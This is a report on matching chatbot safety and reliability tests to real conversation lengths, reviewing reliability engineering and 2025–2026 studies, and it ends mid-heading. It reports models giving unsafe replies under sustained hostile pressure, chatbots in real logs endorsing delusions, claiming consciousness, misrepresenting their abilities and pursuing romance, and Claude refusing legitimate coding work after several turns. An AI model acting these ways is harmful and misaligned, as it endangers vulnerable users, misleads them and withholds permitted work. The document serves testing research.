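# Matching pre-deployment tests of AI chatbots to the real distribution of conversation lengths

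## What an operational profile is and why conversation length belongs in it

Before releasing a new model for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, a company tests it mostly with single messages or short exchanges. After release, many conversations are also short, but some run to hundreds of messages. Tests that stop after three messages provide no direct evidence of how the model behaves after three hundred. To get that evidence, testers need test conversations that resemble real ones in both length and user behavior. Software engineers worked out much of the method for building such tests decades before these chatbots existed.

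A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. A *conversation* is all the turns in one chat thread. Some models also work as agents, carrying out tasks by running programs, searching the web or using other tools. An agent's *trajectory* is the full sequence of its steps, including tool calls. *Behavioural drift* is a change in how a model behaves as a conversation or trajectory grows. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same throughout, so the accumulated text is the place to look for a cause.

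### Musa's method

An *operational profile* is a list of the kinds of use a system will get, each with its probability of occurring. It belongs to software reliability engineering, a discipline that starts from a numerical description of use. The discipline grew out of John Musa's work as a software manager at Bell Labs in 1973, when he was under pressure to deliver more reliable software faster and at lower cost. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) described a systematic way to develop a profile and to divide development effort among a system's functions according to how much people use them.

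Musa's worked example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service he adapted from a real AT&T project. The team first lists the operations, such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call, and assigns a probability to each. It then divides the test cases in proportion to those probabilities, so fax calls received 17 percent of Fone Follower's 500 test cases, or 85. Within an operation, testers pick at random among the sets of inputs that the software handles differently. They run the tests according to the same probabilities, adjusted for critical operations, which may be rare but do great damage when they fail.

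People new to the method tend to worry about where the probabilities come from. Musa says the business side of a company usually has them, since a new product rarely wins approval without an estimate of how much customers will use it. He adds that a flawed profile is still far better than none, but offers no data for this. A telephone service is also an easier case than a chatbot, because it has a short list of operations while a chatbot accepts any text. Conversation length, though, is one of the few properties of chatbot use that a company can simply count.

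In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for European Space Agency suppliers, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) use "statistical testing" to mean testing with randomly generated cases whose probabilities match those in actual use. In their view, only this kind of testing directly supports reliability estimates. It also tends to find the most frequent failures first, which makes repairs efficient but leaves rare failures until last.

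Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, testers pick hard or suspicious cases to find and fix faults. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether it fails rarely enough. Benchmarks that collect difficult tasks are closer to debug testing, and the number of faults they expose is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao illustrates this with an old study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

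### Reliability and failure on demand

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, take their definition of software reliability from the American National Standards Institute: the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Some systems act only when something calls on them, as a nuclear reactor's protection system does. For these, engineers count demands instead of hours. The basic quantity is then the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the next demand, drawn at random from the operational profile, ends in failure:

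probability of failure on demand = sum over all kinds of use of (share of use × probability of failure in that kind of use)

A conventional program in a fixed state either always fails on an exact input or never does, so the second factor is the fraction of demands of that kind on which it fails. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can fail on one run and pass on the next, and the second factor must also average over runs.

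An imaginary general-purpose assistant has a million conversations a day and one type of serious failure, such as dangerous medical advice. The table sorts its conversations into *length classes*, each a range of lengths that testers treat as one group. All the numbers are invented.

| Length class | Share of conversations | Average turns | Probability of failure per conversation | Conversations with a failure per day |
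| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 turns | 90% | 3 | 0.1% | 900 |
| 11 to 50 turns | 9% | 20 | 1% | 900 |
| 51 to 200 turns | 0.9% | 90 | 5% | 450 |
| More than 200 turns | 0.1% | 300 | 20% | 200 |
| All | 100% | 5.6 | 0.245% | 2,450 |

The probability of failure on demand is 0.245 percent. A company that tested only conversations of up to ten turns would measure 0.1 percent and expect 1,000 failures a day instead of 2,450. Conversations of more than 50 turns make up one percent of the total but account for over a quarter of the failures.

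Drawing tests strictly in proportion to the profile would not help much here. A sample of 500 conversations, the size of Musa's test set, would contain four or five from the third class, and there is a 61 percent chance that it would contain none from the fourth. As with Musa's adjustment for critical operations, testers can run far more long conversations than the profile calls for, provided they weight each class by its true share when they combine the results.

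### From telephone calls to language models

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues carry the definition over to language models almost unchanged. For them, reliability is the probability that a model completes the next *n* tasks without failure, when the tasks come at random from an operational profile π:

R(n, π) = Pr(task 1 succeeds, and task 2 succeeds, …, and task n succeeds)

If the tasks are independent, the probability of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − probability of failure on demand)ⁿ. For the imaginary assistant, counting each conversation as one task, the chance of a hundred conversations in a row without the failure is 0.99755¹⁰⁰, or about 78 percent.

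The HIP-LLM method (for hierarchical imprecise probability) sorts tasks into domains such as coding, then into subdomains, and weights each by its share of use. Good results in one subdomain raise the estimates for others in the same domain, especially those with few tests. The method also starts from a range of prior beliefs and produces a range of estimates. Anyone applying it to length classes would need to be careful about how results in one class affect the estimates for others. With thousands of short test conversations and a handful of long ones, the method would pull the estimate for long conversations towards the estimate for short ones, making the model look too reliable in long conversations if it gets worse as conversations grow.

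In their data, the profile affects one model's estimated success rate much more than another's. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 91 percent of the questions correctly on one reading test and 55 percent on another. If nine tasks in ten resemble the first test, the weighted sum gives a success rate of 87 percent on the next task; if nine in ten resemble the second, it gives 59 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent on the same tests, so the same change lowers its rate only from 89 to 85 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage records and chose the weights themselves, so these figures show how sensitive a model's success rate can be to the mix of tasks, not how often the model succeeds for actual users.

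Zhao points out that two people can use the same model and face different probabilities of failure, because one of them more often does the things at which it fails. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure. The imaginary assistant fails in 0.245 percent of conversations overall, but someone who only has short conversations meets the failure in 0.1 percent of them. Someone who splits their conversations evenly between the first and third classes meets it in 2.55 percent, about 25 times the first person's rate.

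Zhao's paper presents an argument and a research agenda, but no new deployment data. The core argument does not depend on such data, because it follows from the weighted sum whenever failure rates differ between kinds of use and people differ in their mix of uses. Whether failure rates differ by conversation length is an empirical question.

Uses of the same kind also vary. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two 80-turn conversations can differ at least as much as those prompts did, but a length class groups them together.

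### Turns depend on one another

Classical operational testing usually treats demands as independent, meaning that each is a fresh draw from the profile and the system returns to the same starting condition between demands. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues met this condition by clearing the model's context before every question. They say their method does not extend to long-context use or to agents, so it does not cover the conversations this report considers.

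Each reply in a conversation depends on the conversation so far, including the model's own mistakes, and the user's next message responds to that reply. If testers collect 2,000 replies from ten conversations of 200 turns each, and some of those conversations go wrong early and stay wrong, the replies carry far less information than 2,000 separate trials would. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the 2,000 replies carry about as much information as 183 independent ones.

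Much of the same team tried to measure the dependence in a follow-up, *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026). They fed benchmark questions one after another to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 without clearing the history, using one conversation for reasoning and another for coding. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a conversation is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own success rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. For Claude's reasoning questions they settled on three states, with success rates of 95, 66 and 16 percent. The states tended to persist. A conversation in the worst state had a 94 percent chance of still being there at the next question, so a bad spell would last about 16 questions on average.

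In a simulation with strong dependence built into the data, a method that assumed independence gave an uncertainty interval 0.024 wide for the success rate, while the hidden Markov model gave one 0.162 wide. The paper concludes that ignoring dependence can make testers overconfident.

That is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. On Claude's reasoning questions, a three-state model predicted later answers barely better than a single-state model, which assumes no dependence (log scores of −72.2 and −72.4), and in two of the four conversations the single-state model did best. Shuffling the order of the reasoning results should remove any dependence over time, but it made the interval slightly wider. The hidden Markov model also produced a wide interval, 0.146, on simulated data with no dependence, so a good part of the width comes from fitting a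 more complicated model. As Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge, a series of exam questions is also not much like a conversation. The better reason to expect dependence is that each reply becomes part of the input for the next.

### The conversation, or the user, as the unit

The simplest remedy is to treat the whole conversation as one demand. Musa recommended counting failures per "natural unit", such as a telephone call or a transaction, and a conversation is a good natural unit for a chatbot. In Zhao's example of a customer-support assistant that handles billing disputes, a demand begins with a new dispute and ends when the customer has an adequate answer, the assistant refers the case onward, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a preset limit. Testers decide beforehand how each ending counts and give the conversation one verdict, however many turns it took.

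When the conversation is the unit, its length is a property of the demand, much as voice or fax was for Fone Follower. Length belongs in the profile even if the model never drifts, because a longer conversation has more turns in which to fail. Suppose every turn carried the same 1-in-3,000 chance of a first failure. A conversation of three turns would then fail 0.1 percent of the time, as in the table, and one of 300 turns would fail 9.5 percent of the time. The table gives 20 percent for the longest class, and drift could account for the difference.

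The share of each conversation length also depends on whether the profile counts conversations or turns. In the imaginary assistant, conversations of more than 50 turns are one percent of conversations but contain about 20 percent of all turns. A tester who samples single turns is therefore using a different profile from one who samples conversations, and each has to weight the results accordingly.

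Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues object that a single verdict per conversation cannot capture how performance changes along the way, which is a reason to keep the turn-by-turn record even when results are counted by conversation. The profile can also account for what has already happened in a conversation. TMAP's *Statistical usage, Operational profiles and Load profiles*, part of a guide to software testing, describes a profile in terms of how likely the user is to take a given action when the system is in a given condition. For a chatbot, the condition might be that the model has just refused a request, and the action that the user rewords it and tries again. TMAP also advises a separate profile for each type of user whose behaviour differs markedly.

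Conversations can also depend on one another. The same person brings the same worries to many of them, and some assistants carry memories from one chat into the next, so a new thread no longer fully resets the system. In that case, the user is a safer unit than the conversation. Zhao advises testers to record which conversations share a user, so the analysis can treat them as a cluster. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that in research on self-driving cars, fleet averages hid safety-critical differences between individual vehicles. The imaginary assistant's 200 daily failures in the longest class could affect different people every day or the same few hundred heavy users repeatedly, and the probability of failure per conversation would be 0.245 percent either way.

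## What controlled experiments show about behaviour in long conversations

Long conversations may fail more often than short ones for four reasons. Every extra turn is another chance to fail. The model has more text to process, and some models handle long inputs badly. Earlier text may also worsen the model's responses if it contains a user's repeated demands, instructions that have since changed, or the model's own mistakes. And the people still typing at turn 200 differ from those who left after turn 2, so they may be asking for things the model handles badly from the start. Extra turns and a different mix of users can raise the failure rate even if the model's behaviour doesn't change during a conversation.

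Usage figures alone cannot separate these causes. In the imaginary assistant, extra turns account for only about half of the 20 percent failure rate in the longest class. The other half could come from drift or from the mix of users. If 64 percent of the longest conversations came from people whose questions carry a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of failure per turn, and the remaining conversations carried the usual 1-in-3,000 chance, the class would fail 20 percent of the time without any drift.

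The right test design depends on why chatbots fail in long conversations. If the only cause were the number of turns, a company could measure the failure rate in short conversations and calculate the rate for longer ones. If the cause were the length of the text, testers could put any long text before a test question. Harm from accumulated content or pressure appears only in conversations that contain it, and a company has to look at real use to learn which users stay for long conversations. Experimenters can separate some of these causes because they control the length and content of each conversation. Most also use scripted or simulated users (language models that play the user), so users don't drop out from boredom.

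### Hostile users who persist

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. In each conversation, a second copy of the same model played a hostile user who kept pursuing one harmful request. The experiment used only two such requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A single classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

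The paper counts depth in single messages, starting at 0 with the opening request, so the model's replies fall at odd depths. Depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. The longest conversations therefore have 51 turns.

For the shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis built ten complete trees for each model and request. The model gave two alternative replies to the opening request, the hostile user gave two follow-ups to each, and so on to depth 11, which produced 2,048 paths per tree. Complete trees soon become too large to compute, so for the long conversations the researchers followed 2,500 single paths per model and request. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

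| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, but that cannot explain this decline, because each figure describes replies at one depth. Scoring each conversation only once, as safe or unsafe, would have hidden the decline. Even if a model gave unsafe replies at a constant rate of 10 percent, and the replies were independent, 99.5 percent of 51-turn conversations would contain at least one. A changing mix of users cannot explain the decline either, since the hostile user stays throughout. The remaining explanations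 are the longer context and the accumulated pressure, which grow together here. Salmani and Lewis attribute the decline to sustained persistence rather than length alone, and leave open how it works.

As the conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the hostile user's messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Increasingly explicit requests are therefore unlikely to explain the decline, and the model's earlier concessions may make later ones more likely. But a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a bland follow-up question, as the paper acknowledges. The classifier may also rate a reply more harshly when the conversation around it is hostile.

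The timing of the decline is probably the most useful result for someone planning tests. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply, and the next 45 replies brought a further drop of 16 to 23 percentage points. A test with six turns of pressure would therefore have revealed most of the problem, which a test of only the first refusal would have missed almost entirely.

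The percentages are a poor forecast for any commercial chatbot because they come from only two harmful requests and three small models. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the figures for later turns mix new failures with the continuation of old ones. They therefore don't measure the chance that a model that has behaved well for fifty turns will fail on the next.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

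Models can also do worse over several turns when the user is cooperative. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took task instructions that models usually receive whole and split each into pieces. The first piece stated the general aim and each later one added a detail. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn, whichever best fitted the conversation. The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and school mathematics. Each model attempted each instruction ten times per condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

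Scores fell by an average of 39 percent when models received an instruction in pieces, one at a time, instead of complete in one message. To check whether the rewording caused the drop, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. Scores with the list were 95.1 percent of those with the complete instruction. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the complete instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 when the pieces came one at a time.

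The design rules out most other explanations. All the tasks fitted within 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and most within 8,000, which is short for these models. No simulated user gave up. Extra turns helped the models, because each conversation was scored on its best answer and more turns meant more attempts.

The remaining explanations are how the information arrived and what the model did in the meantime. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. In one variation, the simulated user restated every piece of information in a final message. Scores improved but still fell short of the single-message level, so something from the earlier turns was still lowering them after the model had all the information it needed.

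The models mainly lost consistency. Laban and colleagues define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability more than doubled. In the piece-by-piece condition, good and bad runs of the same instruction typically differed by about 50 points. A tester who runs each conversation once could easily see only a good run or a bad one.

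In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, the damage appeared even in short conversations, as soon as the instruction was split into two pieces. The paper concludes that splitting it further makes little difference. This fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability stayed between 45 and 65 points from two pieces upwards, better than GPT-4o, whose unreliability rose from 49 points with two pieces to 71 with eight.

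A two-turn test can therefore catch this failure, provided the second message completes or changes the task. Many multi-turn benchmarks would miss it, because each of their questions makes sense alone. The experiment offers little evidence about turn 50, let alone turn 200. It is also a stress test with an artificial user, who supplies something new at every turn and always reveals everything in the end. Laban and colleagues plausibly expect real conversations to go worse, since users can misunderstand, change direction or leave out a detail altogether, but their simulation cannot confirm this.

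### Length without relevant content

An experimenter can test whether length alone does harm by lengthening a conversation with material irrelevant to the final question. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*. They rewrote 792 coding tasks as sequences of three instructions, then checked whether the final program worked and was secure. GPT-5 succeeded on 51.4 percent of tasks when given a single instruction, but on only 34.9 percent when the user asked for the program's functions step by step.

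In the comparison, the researchers replaced the first two instructions with unrelated coding tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 56.8 percent of the time with a single instruction and 58 percent after the unrelated tasks, but 38.7 percent after related ones. Results for five other models were similar, although the small Qwen3 8B lost about 6 percentage points after unrelated tasks and 12 after related ones.

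Rawal and colleagues conclude that models struggle with connections between turns and not with long contexts as such. Their evidence supports the first claim well but not the second, because their longer, unrelated input averaged about 566 tokens, which would fit on one printed page. This input is a good control for a three-turn test, but it provides almost no evidence about long conversations.

They also found the opposite failure to those in the hostile conversations. No model refused any of the single-instruction tasks, but some refused legitimate ones after several turns. Claude Sonnet 4 did so most often, at 2.7 percent. In one case it wrote a function that safely evaluated arithmetic, then declined to extend it to general scripts, although it completed the equivalent request when it came as a single message. A test suite that measures only excessive compliance would count such refusals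 as good behaviour.

Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, varied the length and content of conversations separately. They asked three small open models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each question came either alone or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns followed one of four scripts: procedural confirmations with no real content, questions on related topics, vague questions about invented things, or vague questions that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The model answered the target question only once, at the end, so longer conversations did not give it more chances to fail.

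Longer conversations often helped. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, right answers became more likely relative to wrong ones as length increased under all four scripts. DeepSeek-7B showed no clear change under the misleading script and improved under the other three. Qwen2.5-7B improved under the procedural script and stayed about the same under the two harmless scripts with real content. Under the misleading script, it became less accurate and less likely to say it did not know.

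So the effect of length varied, even within one model. Qwen2.5's decline was modest. If the fitted slope applies per turn, twenty turns lower the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about a quarter. DeepSeek-7B answered only 14 percent of isolated questions correctly and responded "I don't know" to 42 percent, so its improvement may partly reflect a greater tendency to attempt an answer as the conversation went on. Still, the results are direct evidence that not every model gets worse with every added turn. Qwen2.5 scored best on isolated questions, so a test that used only those would have missed its decline in longer conversations.

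Twenty-one short turns contain far less text than current models can read. Conversations in *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which models build web pages over a series of requests, easily exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns, but their performance then fell sharply, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the growing context relatively well. Cutting Claude 4 Sonnet's context window, even to 10,000 tokens, improved its later work, which suggests that the volume of text was part of the problem. But the test covered only 12 dialogues, and a shorter window also removes old instructions and the model's own earlier code. Even with the shorter window, the model performed well below its single-turn results.

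### Dozens of turns and newer models

Users in long conversations often state a rule once and expect the model to keep following it. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected such rules from real chat logs, for instance a limit of 100 words per answer, and tested whether ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite followed them in conversations of 50 turns. A language model checked every reply against the rules in force at that point.

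The share of replies that followed a single rule given at the start fell by 26 percent on average between the first turn and the fiftieth. The drop was 38 percent with three rules from the start, and 63 percent when the user began with one rule and added others later. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the most reliable model. Its share fell by at most 12 percent in the easier versions, but by 40 percent when the user added rules over time.

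One version of the test helps separate the effects of length and content. The user replaced the old rule with a new one every ten turns, and each time performance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Length alone therefore did not prevent the models from following instructions. They did worse as a rule got further back in the conversation, or as replies that ignored it accumulated. But performance often fell faster after a replacement than it had the first time, so the longer history may also have had some effect.

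Truncation complicates the single-rule results. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software kept only the most recent part, so some models may no longer have had the rule in their input. Canaverde and colleagues avoid this in a mixed version of the test, where every active rule appears within the previous 15 turns. Performance in that version still dropped by an average of 27 percent.

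*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. Its 209 tasks are based on recurring failures of a large Chinese chatbot. In one, a user mentions early on that there is cat hair all over the couch, spends some forty turns on unrelated subjects, and then asks for flowers for the home, such as lilies. Lilies are deadly to cats, so the chatbot has to connect the request to the earlier remark to answer well. In another, a user revises a price several times, returns to the original, and then asks for the final price list.

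Even GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1 percent of its responses. That figure doesn't measure how much harm length does, because the benchmark has no short version of the same tasks, and its designers picked the tasks partly for their difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored lowest on the two categories with the shortest conversations: holding off on an action until formal conditions were met (12 to 15 turns) and working out what a word such as "it" referred to (18 to 21 turns). It did much better at tracking revised plans in conversations of up to 76 turns, so the number of turns is a poor guide to how hard a conversation is.

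A side experiment with 17 of the configurations is more informative about causes, because Ye and colleagues kept the user's messages the same and changed the replies between them. The table shows average scores out of 100 for three of the categories.

| Category | Model's own earlier replies | Earlier replies by GPT-5.5 | User messages only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembering a passing remark | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
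| Tracking revised plans | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding off on an action | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

The models did much better on revised plans when their own earlier replies were removed. Removing replies also shortens the conversation, but length is unlikely to be the cause, because the models scored just as high with GPT-5.5's replies in place of their own, and those replies take up room too (middle column). The cause is probably outdated or mistaken material in the model's own summaries. On passing remarks, good earlier replies helped, often by turning an aside, such as one about a cat, into an explicit requirement. The scores come from one run and one grader, so small differences mean little, but the 14-point gap on revised plans is hard to dismiss.

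This result may help explain why a third benchmark, *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller effects. It gave models the same request either alone or after up to seven related turns. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, and the final request always made sense by itself. A language model judged whether each response was better than a reference answer. GPT-5.2 won 1.3 percentage points less often in the longer conversations, GPT-5 Chat 5.0 points less often, and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 points more often. The models did not have to respond after their own earlier mistakes or combine scattered pieces of a request, so these small gaps are compatible with the large losses that Laban and colleagues measured.

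The benchmark's other measure gave less favourable results. The judge directly compared each model's response in a conversation with the same model's response to the isolated request. The in-conversation response won 41.1 percent of the time for GPT-5 Nano and 47.6 percent for GPT-5.2, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This comparison did not correct for response length, so a model that avoids repeating what it has already covered might lose to its own more complete standalone answer.

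Training can also change how much a model deteriorates in multi-turn conversations. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of the open model Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations, which cut the gap between isolated and multi-turn requests from 13.9 points to 1.0. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 66.7 to 61.4, though another training method largely avoided this drop. A company therefore cannot assume that a new version of its assistant will deteriorate at the same rate as the last one, and has to run the long tests again.

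Performance in one kind of long conversation does not carry over to others either. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came first in SEQUOR and last in Hy-MultiTurn. Its competitors in Hy-MultiTurn were stronger, but following a standing rule about format is also a different skill from keeping track of a price that changes five times.

### The users who stay

Experiments with simulated users cannot show what happens as real people drop out. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) comes closer because it takes its follow-up questions from real patients' discussion threads. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question in a thread, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third, then stayed around 60.

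All 238 threads contain at least three questions, so threads ending early cannot explain the initial fall. The follow-up questions may be harder, though, and the benchmark does not control for this by placing the same question at different positions, as Neergaard and colleagues did. From the fourth question on, the number of threads drops to 109, then 61, then 40. The levelling-off could therefore mean that GPT-5 stops getting worse or, equally, that the patients who asked more questions had problems it handles well.

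Comparing scores on the first three questions between threads that stopped there and threads that continued could show whether the two groups already differed. If they did, part of any later change would come from which threads continued. A company can make the same comparison in its own chat logs before treating a rising or falling failure rate as drift.

The bias can go in either direction. People who get bad advice may leave at once, which makes the remaining conversations look safer than they are. Others may stay because the model keeps failing them, or because they hope it will eventually give in.

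### Failures that short tests miss

How long a test needs to be depends on the failure it is meant to detect. Trouble with requests spread over several messages shows up within two or three turns, as long as the later messages depend on the earlier ones. Detecting refusals that weaken under pressure takes somewhat longer, and the test has to continue after the first refusal. On the evidence from Salmani and Lewis, a suite with six turns of pressure would be much better than one that stops at the first reply, but it would still overstate how safe these models are after fifty turns.

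Other failures depend on something said many turns earlier, so a three-turn test cannot detect them. For example, a model may forget a remark from forty turns ago or stop following a rule after fifty turns. Testers can reproduce some of these cases by writing the earlier part of the conversation themselves, but if they fill it with another model's careful replies, they may remove the mistakes that would have caused the failure. Ye and colleagues found that this happened with revised plans. At least some long tests therefore need to use the tested model's own earlier replies.

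Short tests are also an unreliable way to choose between models. The model that answers isolated questions best may also be the one most affected by a misleading conversation, as Qwen2.5 was. The newest models in these experiments, 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, still lose track of details over a few dozen turns, but how much and in what way varies a good deal between models.

None of the experiments with a stated number of turns goes beyond 76. The imaginary assistant's longest class of conversations starts at 200 turns and averages 300, so its 20 percent failure rate is well outside the tested range. The decline under hostile pressure slowed after the first few turns, which might suggest that behaviour eventually settles. In SEQUOR, accumulating rules kept causing problems up to the last turn, which suggests that it may not. Extending either curve to turn 300 would be guesswork,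 and some of the serious harm in real chat logs comes from conversations at least that long.

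## What deployed systems show about long conversations

Some real conversations run far beyond the 76 turns that the experiments reached, including some in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed these logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The Stanford-led study covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 conversations per user and 82 messages (roughly 41 turns) per conversation.

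Conversation lengths varied widely around these averages. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven turns, and the longest had 5,067, or about 2,500 turns. One user supplied 31 percent of the messages, while five users supplied only one conversation each. Still, 18 of the 19 users' logs included a conversation of more than 400 messages, which is roughly where the imaginary assistant's longest class begins.

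Every log contained signs of delusional thinking. Some users believed that the chatbot was conscious, and others believed that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or gained supernatural powers. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Of the messages for which the researchers could identify the model, 81 percent involved GPT-4o and 12 percent involved GPT-5, so the logs are weak evidence about models released in 2026.

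### How the researchers coded the messages

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. Because there were so many messages, they used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label them. For each code, Gemini read a message along with the three before it and scored the message from 0 to 10. A score counted as a match if it reached the cutoff, which was seven for most codes and nine for the rest.

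As a check, three researchers labelled each of 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61 among the researchers and 0.57 between Gemini and the researchers' majority verdict. Gemini had already flagged half of the messages. Among the other 280, picked at random, Gemini found a match 49 times and the researchers 25 times, so Gemini probably overcounts some codes.

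The researchers then estimated, for each code, whether conversations continued longer after a message with that code than after one without it. They continued for more than twice as many messages after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Three kinds of chatbot message were also associated with longer conversations: claims to be conscious, false claims about the chatbot's abilities, and statements that the user or the chat had some grand significance. The table shows how common these codes were, first as a share of all messages by that speaker, calculated from the study's counts, and then as an average that weights users equally.

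| Code | Share of all messages | Average share per user | Agreement between Gemini and researchers (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 22% | 9% | 0.90 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 14% | 6% | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies consciousness | 24% | 21% | 0.89 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 40% | 37% | 0.25 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 36% | 38% | 0.24 |

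The labels for the last two codes are barely reliable, and each kappa in the table is based on only 20 messages. The labels for a chatbot's romantic messages are much more reliable, but those messages came disproportionately from the heaviest users, which is why the first two columns differ so much. Part of the link with length could therefore come from differences between people, since those who had a romance with a chatbot also wrote to it a great deal.

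The comparison is also easy to misread because it matches messages by their relative position in the conversation. At a given relative position, the number of messages remaining is proportional to the conversation's total length. At the halfway point, for example, 50 messages remain in a conversation of 100 and 500 in one of 1,000. The analysis would therefore find a link even if romantic messages appeared only near the end of conversations that were already long. A company with its own logs could instead take all conversations that reached message 50 and check whether those with a romantic message by that point went on longer.

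### Whether length causes the harm or results from it

Moore and colleagues leave open whether romance and claims of consciousness keep people talking, or whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations so that such messages appear. Something else could also cause both the long conversations and the messages. Someone in a manic episode may sleep less, type more and hold stranger beliefs, whatever the chatbot writes. In that case, testers would learn very little from small talk stretched to 300 turns, and would have to include distressed users in long tests.

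Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied how users and chatbots influenced each other in the same 19 users' logs. They labelled 15 percent of user messages and 29 percent of chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion. In their statistical model, each such message temporarily raises the odds of further ones, both from the other party and from the same sender. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs clearly worse, which counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo what users already believe.

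The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing almost four-fifths of its strength with each further chatbot message, while the chatbot's effect on itself lost only about a quarter. New delusional messages often arrived before the effect of the old ones had faded, so the effects accumulated. On average, the chatbot's own earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion.

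Mehta and colleagues are clear that these patterns over time don't prove cause. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, so they tested whether one party's past messages help predict the other's next one. An unmeasured factor could still drive both parties' messages. Their statistical model also gives each user, but not each conversation, a separate baseline. If someone discusses recipes in one chat and prophecy in another, the second will contain long runs of delusional messages from both sides, and the model will count some of that as one party influencing the other. The labelling may add to this, since the language model that labelled each message also saw the three before it.

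The chatbot's influence on itself is therefore probably smaller than estimated, but independent evidence suggests it exists. Ye and colleagues found in a controlled test that models tracked revised plans better when their own earlier replies were removed. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one. This is good advice even if the estimates are too high, because some harmful replies are inevitable among billions of messages a week.

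### Why the logs cannot give a failure rate

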